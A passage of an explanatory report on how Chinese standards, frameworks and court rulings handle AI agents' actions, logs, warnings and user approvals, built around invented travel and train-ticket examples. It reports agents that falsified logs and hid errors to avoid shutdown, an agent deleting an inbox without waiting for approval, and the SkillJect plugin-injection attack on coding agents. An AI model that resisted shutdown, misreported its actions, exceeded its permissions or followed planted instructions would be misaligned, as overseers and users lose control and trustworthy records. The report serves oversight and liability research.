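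The planned standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*, would have far more force because it would be mandatory. The CAC is in charge of it, and China Mobile, the electronics standards institute and the national emergency response centre are leading the drafting. Xinhua reports that it is meant to turn broad safety limits into requirements that inspectors can test, and to provide a legal basis for supervision and market access. The risks that prompted it include misuse of tools and "deviation from intent". A test for deviation from intent would address the traveller's problem more directly than an identity code does, because ClaimFinch could have a valid code and still cancel her ticket.

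Industry bodies have moved faster. On 10 June, Xinhua's website and CAICT released a guide that grades assistant-type agents from L1, with basic protection, to L5, with layered defences and auditable records. L4 covers cooperation across systems and organisations. The guide calls for identity checks between agents and human review of high-risk operations. Xinhua says that in finance, a person must review every operation involving funds, and the provider must be able to trace the whole transaction.

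Special requirements apply only to government, finance and healthcare. Travel is not included, though refunds might fall under the finance rule. The guide is voluntary, and its publisher has a commercial interest in part of it. The guide recommends that agents draw on authoritative knowledge bases and gives Xinhua's own material as an example.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The Framework covers AI risks in general. Version 1.0, from September 2024, set out principles and broad categories of risk. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 with more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares it to an instruction manual. Under Version 2.0, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a system, companies should check outside tools for flaws before deployment,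 and operators should keep logs and watermark content. The technical measures also include kill switches.

Version 3.0, of 14 September 2026, gives agents much more attention. In an interview excerpted by China Daily, Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that earlier online services mostly brought real-world information and activities into cyberspace, while agents' actions begin in software and have effects outside it. The new version identifies risks from agents and from embodied AI, such as robots, and calls for stronger safety management of open-source software and supply chains. Wen discusses risks more than controls, so the measures in version 2.0 are a more concrete guide to the Framework's approach to records and human intervention.

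Those measures would help the airline more than the traveller. A kill switch could stop ClaimFinch before it cancelled anyone else's ticket, and returning to an earlier version could remove the fault, but neither would give the traveller her seat back. To do that, the airline needs a way to reverse the transaction and a log that shows which transactions to reverse.

The Framework isn't mandatory. Wen describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products, and thinks companies can win users' trust by adopting its recommendations. He also wants protection to match the specific risks that emerge, rather than follow a fixed balance between safety and innovation. For agents, this could mean light checks on an assistant that compares fares and strict ones on an assistant that can cancel bookings.

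### Privacy and surveillance

Better tracing also makes it easier to watch people. China's real-name rules already let investigators trace a post to a person. If every agent carried a registered code and every company logged it, officials could follow a person's errands across businesses that used to hold separate records. For example, an airline has a record of a customer's trip, a pharmacy has one of her medicine and a law firm has one of her divorce. Her AI assistant's log might cover all three, along with the words she used to ask for help, so a leak from the company that runs the assistant could expose far more than a leak from any of the others.

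The codes don't by themselves link an agent to its user. MIIT describes registration for agents, not for the people who use them, and the code fields that Liu and colleagues list don't include a user. An airline that logged ClaimFinch's code would learn nothing about the traveller from it. To identify her, investigators would have to ask the assistant's provider.

But some versions of the system would remove that protection. If the code identified each user's own copy of an assistant, it would work as a pseudonym that linked her activity across shops. A discovery service could learn that the user behind the pseudonym was looking for a divorce lawyer in Chengdu. People who run OpenClaw on their own laptops have no provider between them and the register, so they would probably have to register themselves if codes became compulsory for their agents too.

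The main reply is that an agent has no legal personality, so the traveller needs an identifiable person or company to hold liable. Xinhua reported that Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, told a security conference in mid-2026 that it was still hard to define responsibility when agents sign contracts and carry out transactions. It would be even harder if the agents were anonymous.

This is a good reason to identify the companies behind agents, but a weaker reason to identify users to everyone. The traveller needs to know who runs ClaimFinch, and the airline needs to know that someone will take responsibility for ClaimFinch's commands. Neither needs a central record of what she asked for. Her provider could keep her name and disclose it only in a dispute or in response to a lawful demand.

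China's Personal Information Protection Law and generative AI measures also bar companies from collecting unnecessary personal information. For example, a company would struggle to justify having its refund agent keep a customer's medical history. These limits give users some protection against companies but much less against the state, because the duty to assist the police applies to any records a company has lawfully kept. The best protection against both is to keep users' details out of shared registers and to delete the logs once the time for disputes has passed.

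### Who acted, and why

Even if ClaimFinch is genuine, its credential is valid and all three companies agree that it cancelled the ticket, they could still disagree about why. *AI Identity* argues that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do, partly because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Planted instructions can also change an agent's behaviour without changing its model or credential. A Siemens cybersecurity executive who spoke to 科技日报 wanted to know whether an agent's purpose was clear, as well as whether someone had verified its identity.

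Logs offer some evidence of purpose, but an agent may not record its actions honestly. AI Safety in China describes an experiment by researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, which is helping to lead work on the mandatory standard. They gave agents tasks that the agents could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. When an agent perceived that it might be shut down, it falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers designed the tasks to create a conflict, so the rates don't apply to an ordinary refund. But the falsified logs are a good reason for the booking system, or other software that the agent can't alter, to keep its own record.

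Other researchers are trying to explain agents' failures automatically. Shanghai AI Lab's AgentDoG reviews an agent's actions and diagnoses where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. Its developers released it with a test set of 500 human-verified interactions and reported that it diagnosed failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading general models at the time.

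A tool like this could probably identify where the traveller's question became an order if it had the assistant's log. ClaimFinch's log alone would show only that an agent received an instruction to obtain a refund and carried it out.

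## How courts use warnings, records and the duty of care

If the companies involved can't agree on why an agent cancelled a ticket, the traveller may have to sue. The warnings she saw and the logs the companies kept then become evidence.

Most claims over software in China depend on fault. Under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the traveller would have to show that she suffered harm, that the airline's conduct caused it, and that the airline was at fault, meaning that it acted deliberately or took too little care. The harm is easy to prove if a new ticket cost her 1,200 yuan more than the old one. Causation is harder, because she has to show that the agent cancelled the booking, not her. Fault may be the hardest, since even a careful company's software makes mistakes. A court therefore has to decide which precautions the company should have taken, and it can use the regulators' requirements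 as a list.

### The Ultraman pictures

On 8 February 2024, less than six months after the 2023 generative AI measures took effect, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that an AI platform had infringed a Shanghai company's rights in the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The company had sued the platform's provider, which offered a chatbot and an image generator. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that the platform could produce pictures of the character if a user's prompt included the word "Ultraman".

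The court faulted the platform for not warning users about the risks, labelling its pictures as AI-generated or setting up a complaints channel. None of these measures would have stopped the software from drawing Ultraman. A warning might have put off some users, and a complaints channel could have led the platform to block the pictures sooner. A label would hardly have helped the rights holder, because the pictures would still have been unlicensed. The omissions seem to have mattered mainly as signs that the platform had not taken reasonable care.

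Jiang and Wu, in *The world’s first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, call this the first judgment anywhere on whether a generative AI provider is liable when its output infringes copyright. 呉楠 (2025), in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*, argues that it is reasonable to hold providers liable if they neglect their duty of care, and considers whether Japanese courts could do the same without an equivalent of the Chinese measures. Chinese judges have an easier task because the measures set out what a careful provider does.

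Damages may be small. 徐伟 (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, an article mainly about harm to reputation and similar rights, argues for modest damages because a provider whose model generates unlawful content is usually only negligent, and often few people see the result. 徐伟 would also exclude harm that the content causes further downstream. This reasoning fits a picture in a chat window better than an agent, which can cost its user the full price of a ticket without anyone else seeing anything.

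### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

Notices helped the provider in a case before the Hangzhou Internet Court. On 29 June 2025, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave inaccurate information about one of the campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After the user showed it the university's own admissions information, the chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

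The company replied that a model's output isn't a legally binding promise, that it had taken enough care, and that the user had lost nothing. The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI has no legal personality and can't make a declaration of intent, meaning a statement intended to have legal effect. It also refused to treat the offer of compensation as the company's own.

The court found that the company had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and reminding users that answers might be wrong, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court also classified the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product. This matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful.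 CTILS dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The court also considered what the company had done to make its answers more accurate, so the notice wasn't enough by itself. An airline that added a warning to an untested chatbot would have a weaker defence.

An airline might have a weaker defence than the Hangzhou company. The Hangzhou chatbot was a general-purpose app talking about somebody else's university, and the user could check its answer on the university's website. An airline's chatbot talks about the airline's own refunds, so customers have more reason to believe it. The Hangzhou company also never meant to offer anyone 100,000 yuan, and the court ruled that its chatbot's promise didn't bind it. That ruling is less helpful to an airline that has deliberately given its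 agent the power to issue refunds, because the airline has chosen to do business through the software.

Providers have also lost cases over hallucinations. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (姜佩杉, 2026), an article in the courts' official newspaper, mentions one in which an AI made up criminal charges and the court held the provider liable. Someone falsely accused of a crime may never have used the chatbot, so an on-screen warning does not protect them.

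In another Hangzhou case, two companies ran AI writing tools that produced invented recommendations for a social media platform. The court found unfair competition and ordered them to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan in damages, according to OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). A warning that the text might be false would have been pointless because the tools produced false recommendations.

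The harm in all four disputes came from content, and no court had to decide whether a user had authorised an agent's action.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinion

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a 24-item Opinion on AI disputes to guide lower courts. It took effect the same day. The Opinion applies existing statutes, such as the Civil Code, to AI and doesn't create a separate system of liability. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different results in such cases.

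Item 3 makes fault the rule unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. To decide whether someone was at fault, and how seriously, courts should consider:

- the setting in which people use the AI
- its degree of autonomy
- the transparency of the technology and of information about it
- the potential risks and how far they extend
- the preventive measures that developers and providers took, and what was technically possible
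- the user's ability to foresee and control the harm

User notices fall under transparency, and confirmation steps fall under preventive measures. A booking system that can require a code from the traveller's phone also shows that a confirmation step is technically possible, so an airline without one would find it harder to defend itself.

Item 3 lists autonomy without indicating which side it favours. Yablonskaya reads it to mean that more autonomy brings a higher duty of care, which is sensible because users have less chance to catch a mistake when the software acts alone. The provider also chose to release the agent and gave it its powers, which weakens the opposite argument, that a provider couldn't have foreseen what a highly autonomous agent would do. Merits & Tree writes that under the companion measures, providers can't reduce their responsibility by blaming the machine's "autonomous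 behaviour", and courts may well reject the same excuse for agents.

Physical products get stricter treatment. *规则转译* (孙昊亮, 2026) explains that self-driving cars and similar products fall under product liability because they can directly injure people or damage property. To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers its purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user has. Robots presumably fall into this group too. The distinction is easy to apply to a car but less convincing for agents, because software that empties a bank account can do more damage than a robot vacuum cleaner.

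Item 7 separately covers generated content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights. The provider is liable if the victim notifies it and it doesn't promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the model from generating the content. The notice must include the victim's identity and initial evidence. If a user deliberately induced the model to produce the content, the user is also liable.

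The rule resembles the "safe harbour" for websites, which generally protects a site until someone complains. 姜佩杉 reports that the court's judicial committee wanted an exception for companies that ignore obvious infringements, and that courts may use Article 1197 of the Civil Code to make one. Under that article, a provider that knows or should know that users are infringing other people's rights can be liable even if nobody has sent it a notice. Complaint records can therefore help a provider if they show that it reacted within an hour, or help the claimant if they show that it received 300 similar complaints and did nothing.

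Judge 李剑 told reporters that nobody escapes liability for copyright infringement just because an AI generated the content (刘言, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*). Liability should instead match each party's control and duty of care.

For open-source code, though, a warning can determine whether the developer is liable. 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that courts may find someone not liable if they offer a code module free of charge and have publicly explained its functions and security risks. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), the law professor 申卫星 says the exemption is justified because such developers charge nothing and can't control what others do with their code. The exemption could protect the developer of a program like OpenClaw, but a traveller who had installed the program herself might then have nobody to sue unless a cloud platform or plugin supplier had been careless.

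The law professor 方建中 (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, welcomes the Opinion but thinks that its standard for finding fault and the limits of its exemptions for open and closed models need to be more workable. Item 3 does leave judges a lot of freedom because it assigns no weights to the factors. Two courts could agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether its provider was careless.

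### Logs as evidence

A claimant usually knows much less about the system than the company does. The traveller can take a screenshot of her question, but only the companies can show how the agent interpreted it and which command it sent. How much this hurts her case depends on the kind of claim.

In some cases the law presumes fault. 朱晓峰 (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, applies presumed fault to companies that process personal information and ordinary fault to everyone else. In the Heron Travel example, in which an AI agent emailed 40,000 customers' details to a stranger, the agency would have to prove that it had been careful, which would be hard without logs.

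| Type of claim | What the claimant has to show | What the company's records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm from software | Harm, causation and fault | Which precautions the company took |
| Generated content that harms reputation or privacy | Harm, and a notice that the provider didn't act on promptly | When the notice arrived and what the provider did |
| Mishandled personal information | Harm and causation | That the company wasn't at fault |
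| Generated content that infringes copyright | That the AI produced it and that it is substantially similar to the original | Where the training data came from and how the model works |
| Defective physical product | Harm, causation and a defect | How the product behaved and how much control the user had |

The copyright rule addresses this imbalance. Once the rights holder has made an initial case, a developer that denies infringement must provide evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates. 李剑 explained that other people can't obtain this evidence. They can't obtain an agent's internal log either, but the published copyright rule doesn't cover cancelled tickets.

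The rule for vehicles would be a better model for agents. According to 央视财经's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026), a court can order the manufacturer, seller or operator to hand over true and complete records from the driving system, but only those needed to establish the cause of an accident.

These records can change how much each side pays. Suppose a car with driver assistance causes 200,000 yuan of damage, partly because of a defect and partly because the driver wasn't watching the road. If the records show that the defect was 80% responsible, the manufacturer owes 160,000 yuan. 申卫星 explains that if nobody can determine the shares, the two sides split the damage equally, so the manufacturer would owe only 100,000 yuan. The manufacturer would then be better off if the records disappeared, so the court needs the power to demand them.

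An agent's provider could have the same incentive. If the traveller has to prove fault and a log would prove it, the provider benefits from not keeping one. A court might hold the missing log against the provider, especially if published guidance had recommended keeping it, but item 3 doesn't require the court to. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, recommends combining transparency duties with rules on disclosing evidence to reduce victims' burden of proof.

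The general limitation period for civil claims in China is three years, but the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for only six months. A traveller who complains to the airline, waits for an answer and sues in the eighth month could find that the company has lawfully deleted the evidence. As soon as she discovers the cancellation, she should ask the company in writing to preserve the log.

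Even a complete log may be hard for a judge to interpret. Item 17 requires courts to guide the parties in producing evidence and to use experts and technical investigators where a case raises specialised questions. 方建中 expects blockchain records and algorithm audits to help courts gather evidence. Both would cost money, and a dispute over one airline ticket rarely justifies hiring an expert. In small cases, a log that a judge can read without help would be more useful than a technically perfect one.

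Records also affect which remedies are practical. 徐伟 suggests that a provider whose AI has defamed someone could send a correction to the users who saw the false statement. The provider can do that only if it knows who they were.

### When the user approved the step

A company whose agent caused harm will often argue that the user agreed to the action. Item 3 makes the user's foresight and control relevant, although its wording mainly concerns users who harm other people. If a Heron Travel employee had read the request to email the customer file to an unknown address and pressed "approve", the employee could have foreseen the leak and stopped it. Heron Travel would then find it hard to put all the blame on the agent's supplier.

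When the user is the victim, the provider may argue that she contributed to her own loss. Wu argues that a provider can't automatically rely on this defence, or on the safe harbour, even if the user's conduct directly led to the harm. That seems right, because how much a user's approval should count depends on the information she had when she gave it.

Suppose the traveller saw the prompt "Cancel Friday's flight? You will lose the 1,800-yuan fare" and pressed yes. She knew what would happen and could have prevented it, so she would probably bear the loss. If she saw only "Continue with your refund request?", she could reasonably have expected her money back. And if, three months earlier, she had given the agent general permission to manage bookings, she had some control over it but no warning about this cancellation.

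A log that records only "user approved" would make these three cases look the same. To be useful in court, a log should include the exact words on the screen, when they appeared and how long the permission was meant to last. Careful providers could also use these details to prove that they gave a clear warning.

The rules on driver assistance suggest how a court might divide the loss. A victim can sue the driver and the manufacturer together when a defect and the driver's mistake caused the same damage, so a person's duty to supervise doesn't excuse a faulty product. Manufacturers and sellers are also liable to consumers harmed by misleading claims about a car's level of automation. Similarly, an airline that advertised an agent as able to "take care of everything" would find it hard to argue that its customer should have watched every step. These are only analogies, because the rules cover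 only vehicles.

Courts can sometimes step in before the damage is complete. A person whose face appears in an AI-generated sexual video can ask for an injunction ordering both the AI provider and the person spreading the video to act. But this procedure protects rights such as reputation and privacy, so it wouldn't stop an agent from cancelling a ticket.

### The proposed AI law

Several of these gaps would be easier to close by statute. The government has planned an AI law for years. The State Council's May 2024 legislative plan again listed a draft for submission to the national legislature, according to *人工智能对律师法律服务的影响*, a report by the Beijing bar association (北京市律师协会, 2024). Three groups of legal scholars have also written their own drafts, which have no legal force.

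A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released the earliest expert draft of an AI law. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of it. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote another draft. A statute of this kind could directly require logs and human intervention, and give those duties more legal weight than a departmental measure or a TC260 guide can.

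The third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page "basic law" on 9 April 2026. AI Safety in China describes it as a statement of principles that deliberately leaves the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector to accompany it. Lower-level rules would therefore probably still set how long a company must keep an agent's log, or when a person must approve an action.

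The Nanjing draft would nevertheless fill some gaps. It gives developers, providers, deployers and users different duties (Articles 29–36), which could make it easier to assign responsibility for an agent someone has installed on their own computer. It also gives rights to people affected by AI, such as a bank's loan applicants (Articles 37–42), whom item 6 of the agent Opinions doesn't protect.

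The draft also sorts activities by risk. Article 25 prohibits some uses, including the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 treats others as high-risk, including activities that affect life, safety or major property, and uses in finance, healthcare and employment. An agent that manages investments would probably count as high-risk, but one that cancels a cheap ticket probably wouldn't, even if it did so for thousands of customers, unless regulators counted the customers' losses together.

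Some scholars object to building the law around such lists. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀*, argues that many AI risks come from a mismatch between *neng* and *zhi*, roughly capability and wisdom, and that regulation should fit both to the task. The traveller's agent, for example, had the power to cancel a booking but couldn't recognise a simple question. A regulator following this approach would examine whether an agent's powers exceeded its understanding, not only which sector it was used in. This approach is attractive, but it would be much harder to turn into a legal test than a list of sectors.

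Others oppose a single statute. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. The history of the agent rules gives this argument some support. OpenClaw became popular within months, and a detailed statute written in 2024 might well have treated AI mainly as something that generates text and pictures. But rigidity is mostly a problem for detailed technical rules. A general duty to keep evidence of an agent's actions, or to ask before an irreversible step, wouldn't go out of date when the next model appeared.

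On 31 July 2026, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission said the commission would speed up work on the AI law. Merits & Tree expects the law to clear up uncertainty about data use and responsibility, among other things. On 3 November, the commission again promised faster AI legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Courts could start using those standards to judge fault before the AI law passes.

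## One purchase by an agent, checked against the rules

A court examines an agent's mistake months later, using only the notices and records that survive. What survives depends on what the rules required while the agent was working, and a single small purchase shows how little that can be.

Lin Yue, an invented user, tells the assistant on her new phone, "Get me a train ticket to Shanghai for Friday, under 600 yuan." The assistant, Magpie, compares two sellers. The rail operator's own app has a seat for 575 yuan. RailHare, a reseller, advertises one for 560 yuan, but a line further down its page adds a 220-yuan "seat guarantee" to every order. The page also includes the claim that travel budgets "normally refer to the fare". Magpie accepts this, compares only the 560-yuan fare with her limit, and fills in an order in RailHare's app. The total is 780 yuan. Her phone shows "Pay for your ticket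 to Shanghai?" and she taps yes while getting off a bus.

She has spent 180 yuan over the limit she set, and 205 yuan more than the other seat cost. Nobody hacked anything, the ticket is genuine, and a person approved the payment.

The table shows what Chinese rules require or recommend at each step. "Binding" covers laws, departmental measures and licence conditions. "Policy" means the agent Opinions of May 2026. "Voluntary" means recommended standards, guides and industry pacts.

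| Step | Notice | Record | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | What the service is for (binding); its limitations (voluntary, but regulators use the standard in filing) | The permission and how long it lasts (voluntary) | The user decides what the assistant may do alone (policy) and what needs confirmation (voluntary) |
| Reading pages | Gap: none | Network logs for six months (binding); tool calls (voluntary). Gap: the page itself | None, and probably none needed |
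| Using the seller's app | The seller points out bundled extras (binding). Gap: whether telling an agent is enough | The seller's network logs (binding). Gap: a task number shared with the assistant | The app's developer agrees to let agents in (binding, through device licensing) |
| Payment | The user's right to know about the agent's own decisions (policy). Gap: the price and the limit in the prompt | Proof of what the user authorised (voluntary) | The user keeps the final say (policy) and confirms the payment (voluntary) |
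| Complaint | The procedure, time limits and outcome (binding) | A copy of the user's own data on request (binding). Gap: a stop on deleting logs | Human customer service (voluntary). Gap: a person who must read the complaint |

### A limit made of words

Magpie's maker has binding duties before Lin Yue makes a request. It must file the model and publish what the service is for under the 2023 generative AI measures, and test the phone and the assistant together under MIIT's November notice. None of these duties concerns the 600 yuan, which appears only in Lin Yue's request.

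Instructions in ordinary language are a weak control. Bisconti and colleagues cite the case of a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her inbox although she had told it to wait for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from this case that such an instruction isn't necessarily an enforced limit. Magpie didn't even disobey its instruction, but interpreted "under 600 yuan" in a way that allowed it to spend 780.

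An enforced limit would belong in the payment company's system, which could refuse any charge above 600 yuan regardless of what Magpie inferred from a web page. The payment industry's August pact calls for caps on agents' spending. But it is self-regulation, and a general cap of 5,000 yuan a day would seem to satisfy it while still allowing this payment.

Lin Yue could perhaps have found a setting for this herself, but a study of users with far more expertise suggests that few people would. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 agreed that agents need limits set in advance, and some kept lists of things an agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone,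 and the group mostly relied on prompts, as Lin Yue did, rather than standing instructions. One developer couldn't choose the settings because another team had installed the agent.

The voluntary guides on running agents advise users to name risky operations in advance. This is good advice for a company with a security department. On a phone, most cases will depend on the manufacturer's default settings, and no binding rule requires those settings to limit spending to the amount in the user's request.

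### What the agent reads

RailHare's page contains no hidden command, and its sentence about what travel budgets normally refer to is just bad consumer advice. The recommended standard for generative AI services has providers monitor inputs for injection attacks, but a filter built for that purpose looks for instructions to software and could miss this sentence.

Research on deliberate attacks suggests that an attack is more likely to succeed when it looks ordinary. AI Safety in China describes SkillJect, a system that attacks coding agents through their plugins. It hides malicious code in a helper script and adds an innocent-looking instruction to the plugin's documentation, so that running the script seems to be part of the job. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for plainly injected commands. RailHare's sentence is much milder than malware,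 but it also gets past a filter because it looks ordinary.

The records of this step are also limited. Logs kept for six months under the Cybersecurity Law might show that Magpie's servers contacted RailHare's, but not what the page contained. The guide from China's AI Industry Alliance recommends logging tool calls, which would show that Magpie opened the page. Unless the log also includes the content returned, an investigator would have to visit the page again, and RailHare could easily have changed it by then.

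Storing every page an agent opens would be expensive and would create a detailed history of its user's interests. Magpie could keep copies of only the pages it relied on for a price, a date or a condition of sale, which for this purchase means two pages.

Lin Yue rightly has no decision to make here, because asking her to approve each page would get her into the habit of tapping "yes" before anything important happened.

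### Notices that only the agent sees

Magpie can use RailHare's app only because RailHare has agreed to admit agents. MIIT's notice requires that agreement. The rule protects sellers from unwanted agents, but it doesn't protect buyers, because a reseller that earns its profit from a 220-yuan extra has an incentive to admit agents that misunderstand its page.

A binding rule in China, Article 19 of the E-Commerce Law, already covers this kind of extra. It requires sellers to draw consumers' attention prominently to bundled products and forbids them to make such products a default choice. Suppose RailHare's order screen lists the guarantee in large red type. If Lin Yue had booked the ticket herself, she would have seen it and probably gone back to the 575-yuan seat, but Magpie read the screen in her place and continued with the order.

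RailHare can argue that it gave the notice and that Lin Yue chose to have software read it, while she can argue that the law protects consumers' attention and that the notice never reached her. The rules on agents don't settle the point. The most practical solution would be to require an agent to pass on any notice that the law obliges a seller to show a buyer. Item 6 of the Opinions comes close with its right to know about an agent's own decisions, but it is policy, so Lin Yue can't enforce it against Magpie's maker.

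This gap is not limited to train tickets. Much consumer protection works by showing people information when they buy, such as the total price, the cancellation terms, and the fact that a subscription renews. When an agent shops for someone, these notices still appear on screen, but the person doesn't see them.

RailHare's log shows that Lin Yue's account ordered a ticket with a guarantee. If Magpie presented its identity code, the log may also show that an agent placed the order. The log doesn't contain her limit, because nobody sent it to RailHare.

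### A prompt without a price

None of the binding AI rules requires Magpie to stop before paying. The Alliance's guide and the payment pact, both voluntary, call for some form of confirmation. Magpie asked for confirmation, so its maker could claim to have followed both, but the question left out the price, the limit and the extra.

A better prompt would be: "Pay 780 yuan? Your limit was 600. RailHare keeps 220 yuan if you cancel." It takes about three seconds to read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. This could matter to Lin Yue as much as the price, because a mistaken purchase that can be refunded is mostly an inconvenience.

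Vague prompts are a common problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and their users' files, and found that weak review by the user had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had switched on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to read. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often vague prompts do no harm.

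### How people approve

Lin Yue's tap on the bus was fairly typical, even compared with what professionals do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four kinds of oversight among their 17 developers: setting limits beforehand, planning the work together with the agent, watching it in progress, and reviewing the result. Watching was rare, and the few who did it mostly skimmed. One reason may be that the developers gave agents small, quick tasks. Those who noticed an agent going wrong sometimes couldn't steer it back, and had to stop it and start again with a new prompt.

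The developers put most of their effort into reviewing results, and they had developed shortcuts for it. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The first of these shortcuts would have misled Lin Yue, because "Buy a ticket under 600 yuan" was a good plan and the purchase departed from it only at the last step. Review after the fact also works better for code than for shopping, because a developer can discard bad code before anyone uses it.

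Seventeen interviews can identify habits but are too few to show how common they are. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, recruiting them mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. This is the share of developers, not the share of prompts that go unread. It is also self-reported, and may be too low because people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

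Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. Awareness probably isn't the cause, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that public alerts about agents will make people read more carefully. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This looks more like choosing when to supervise than like negligence.

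Yan's experiment is closer to Lin Yue's situation. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds oversaw an agent during a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. A second group had a language model review the actions. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

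The group that wrote rules did worst. Its members wrote 140 rules, four each, so the group had 35 people and faced 245 unwanted actions. About 60% of these (148) went ahead, 133 of them after the user had been asked and had approved. The group that had to approve or reject each action blocked about 20 percentage points more, but roughly 40% still went ahead. With automated review, about 46% did. The study measured what participants decided, not how carefully they read, so some may have read a prompt carefully and liked the idea. People also have less reason to be careful with a simulated inbox than with their own.

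### Counting the prompts

In Yan's day, the user would answer 18 prompts if every action needed approval, but only 11 if the agent asked just about payments, deletions and messages to others. Of the other seven actions, five fell outside all four categories and two only read private data.

The time saved is small because the scripted day had so many consequential actions. An ordinary day involves far more page-reading. Suppose Lin Yue gives Magpie six errands of 25 actions each, and eight of those 150 actions pay, delete or send something. At ten seconds per prompt, confirming every action would take 25 minutes, while confirming only those eight would take 80 seconds.

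| Day | Every action needs approval | Only payments, deletions and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Yan's scripted day (18 actions) | 18 prompts, 3 minutes | 11 prompts, just under 2 minutes |
| Invented ordinary day (150 actions) | 150 prompts, 25 minutes | 8 prompts, 80 seconds |

Users are unlikely to spend 25 minutes a day approving web pages. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. A rule that required approval for every action would in practice lead users to approve actions automatically, without reviewing any of them.

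Under the narrow rule, however, both of the private-data reads in Yan's script would go ahead without the agent asking first, even though they were among the seven unwanted actions. If Magpie opened Lin Yue's bank statements to see what she usually pays for trains, she would never hear about it.

Fewer prompts also don't guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's study, participants who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the unwanted actions. The three designs differed in several ways, so this result can't be attributed to the number of prompts alone. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off those decisions until they were busy. They also didn't reliably save time, counting the time they spent writing rules.

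The rules in the experiment covered whole categories, such as all spending, and it is hard to commit in advance to "always" or "never" for a whole category. It is much easier to commit to a price limit. Lin Yue had already chosen hers when she said "under 600 yuan", and she would have lost nothing if the payment system had enforced it.

Commercial agents offer little help with this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five of them and found that they relied heavily on asking the user. Often the only alternative was review by another language model, over which the user had little or no control. Some developers hope that agents will learn from users' past answers instead, but *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than preference. Magpie might infer from Lin Yue's tap on the bus that she doesn't mind paying 780 yuan.

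### The complaint and the log

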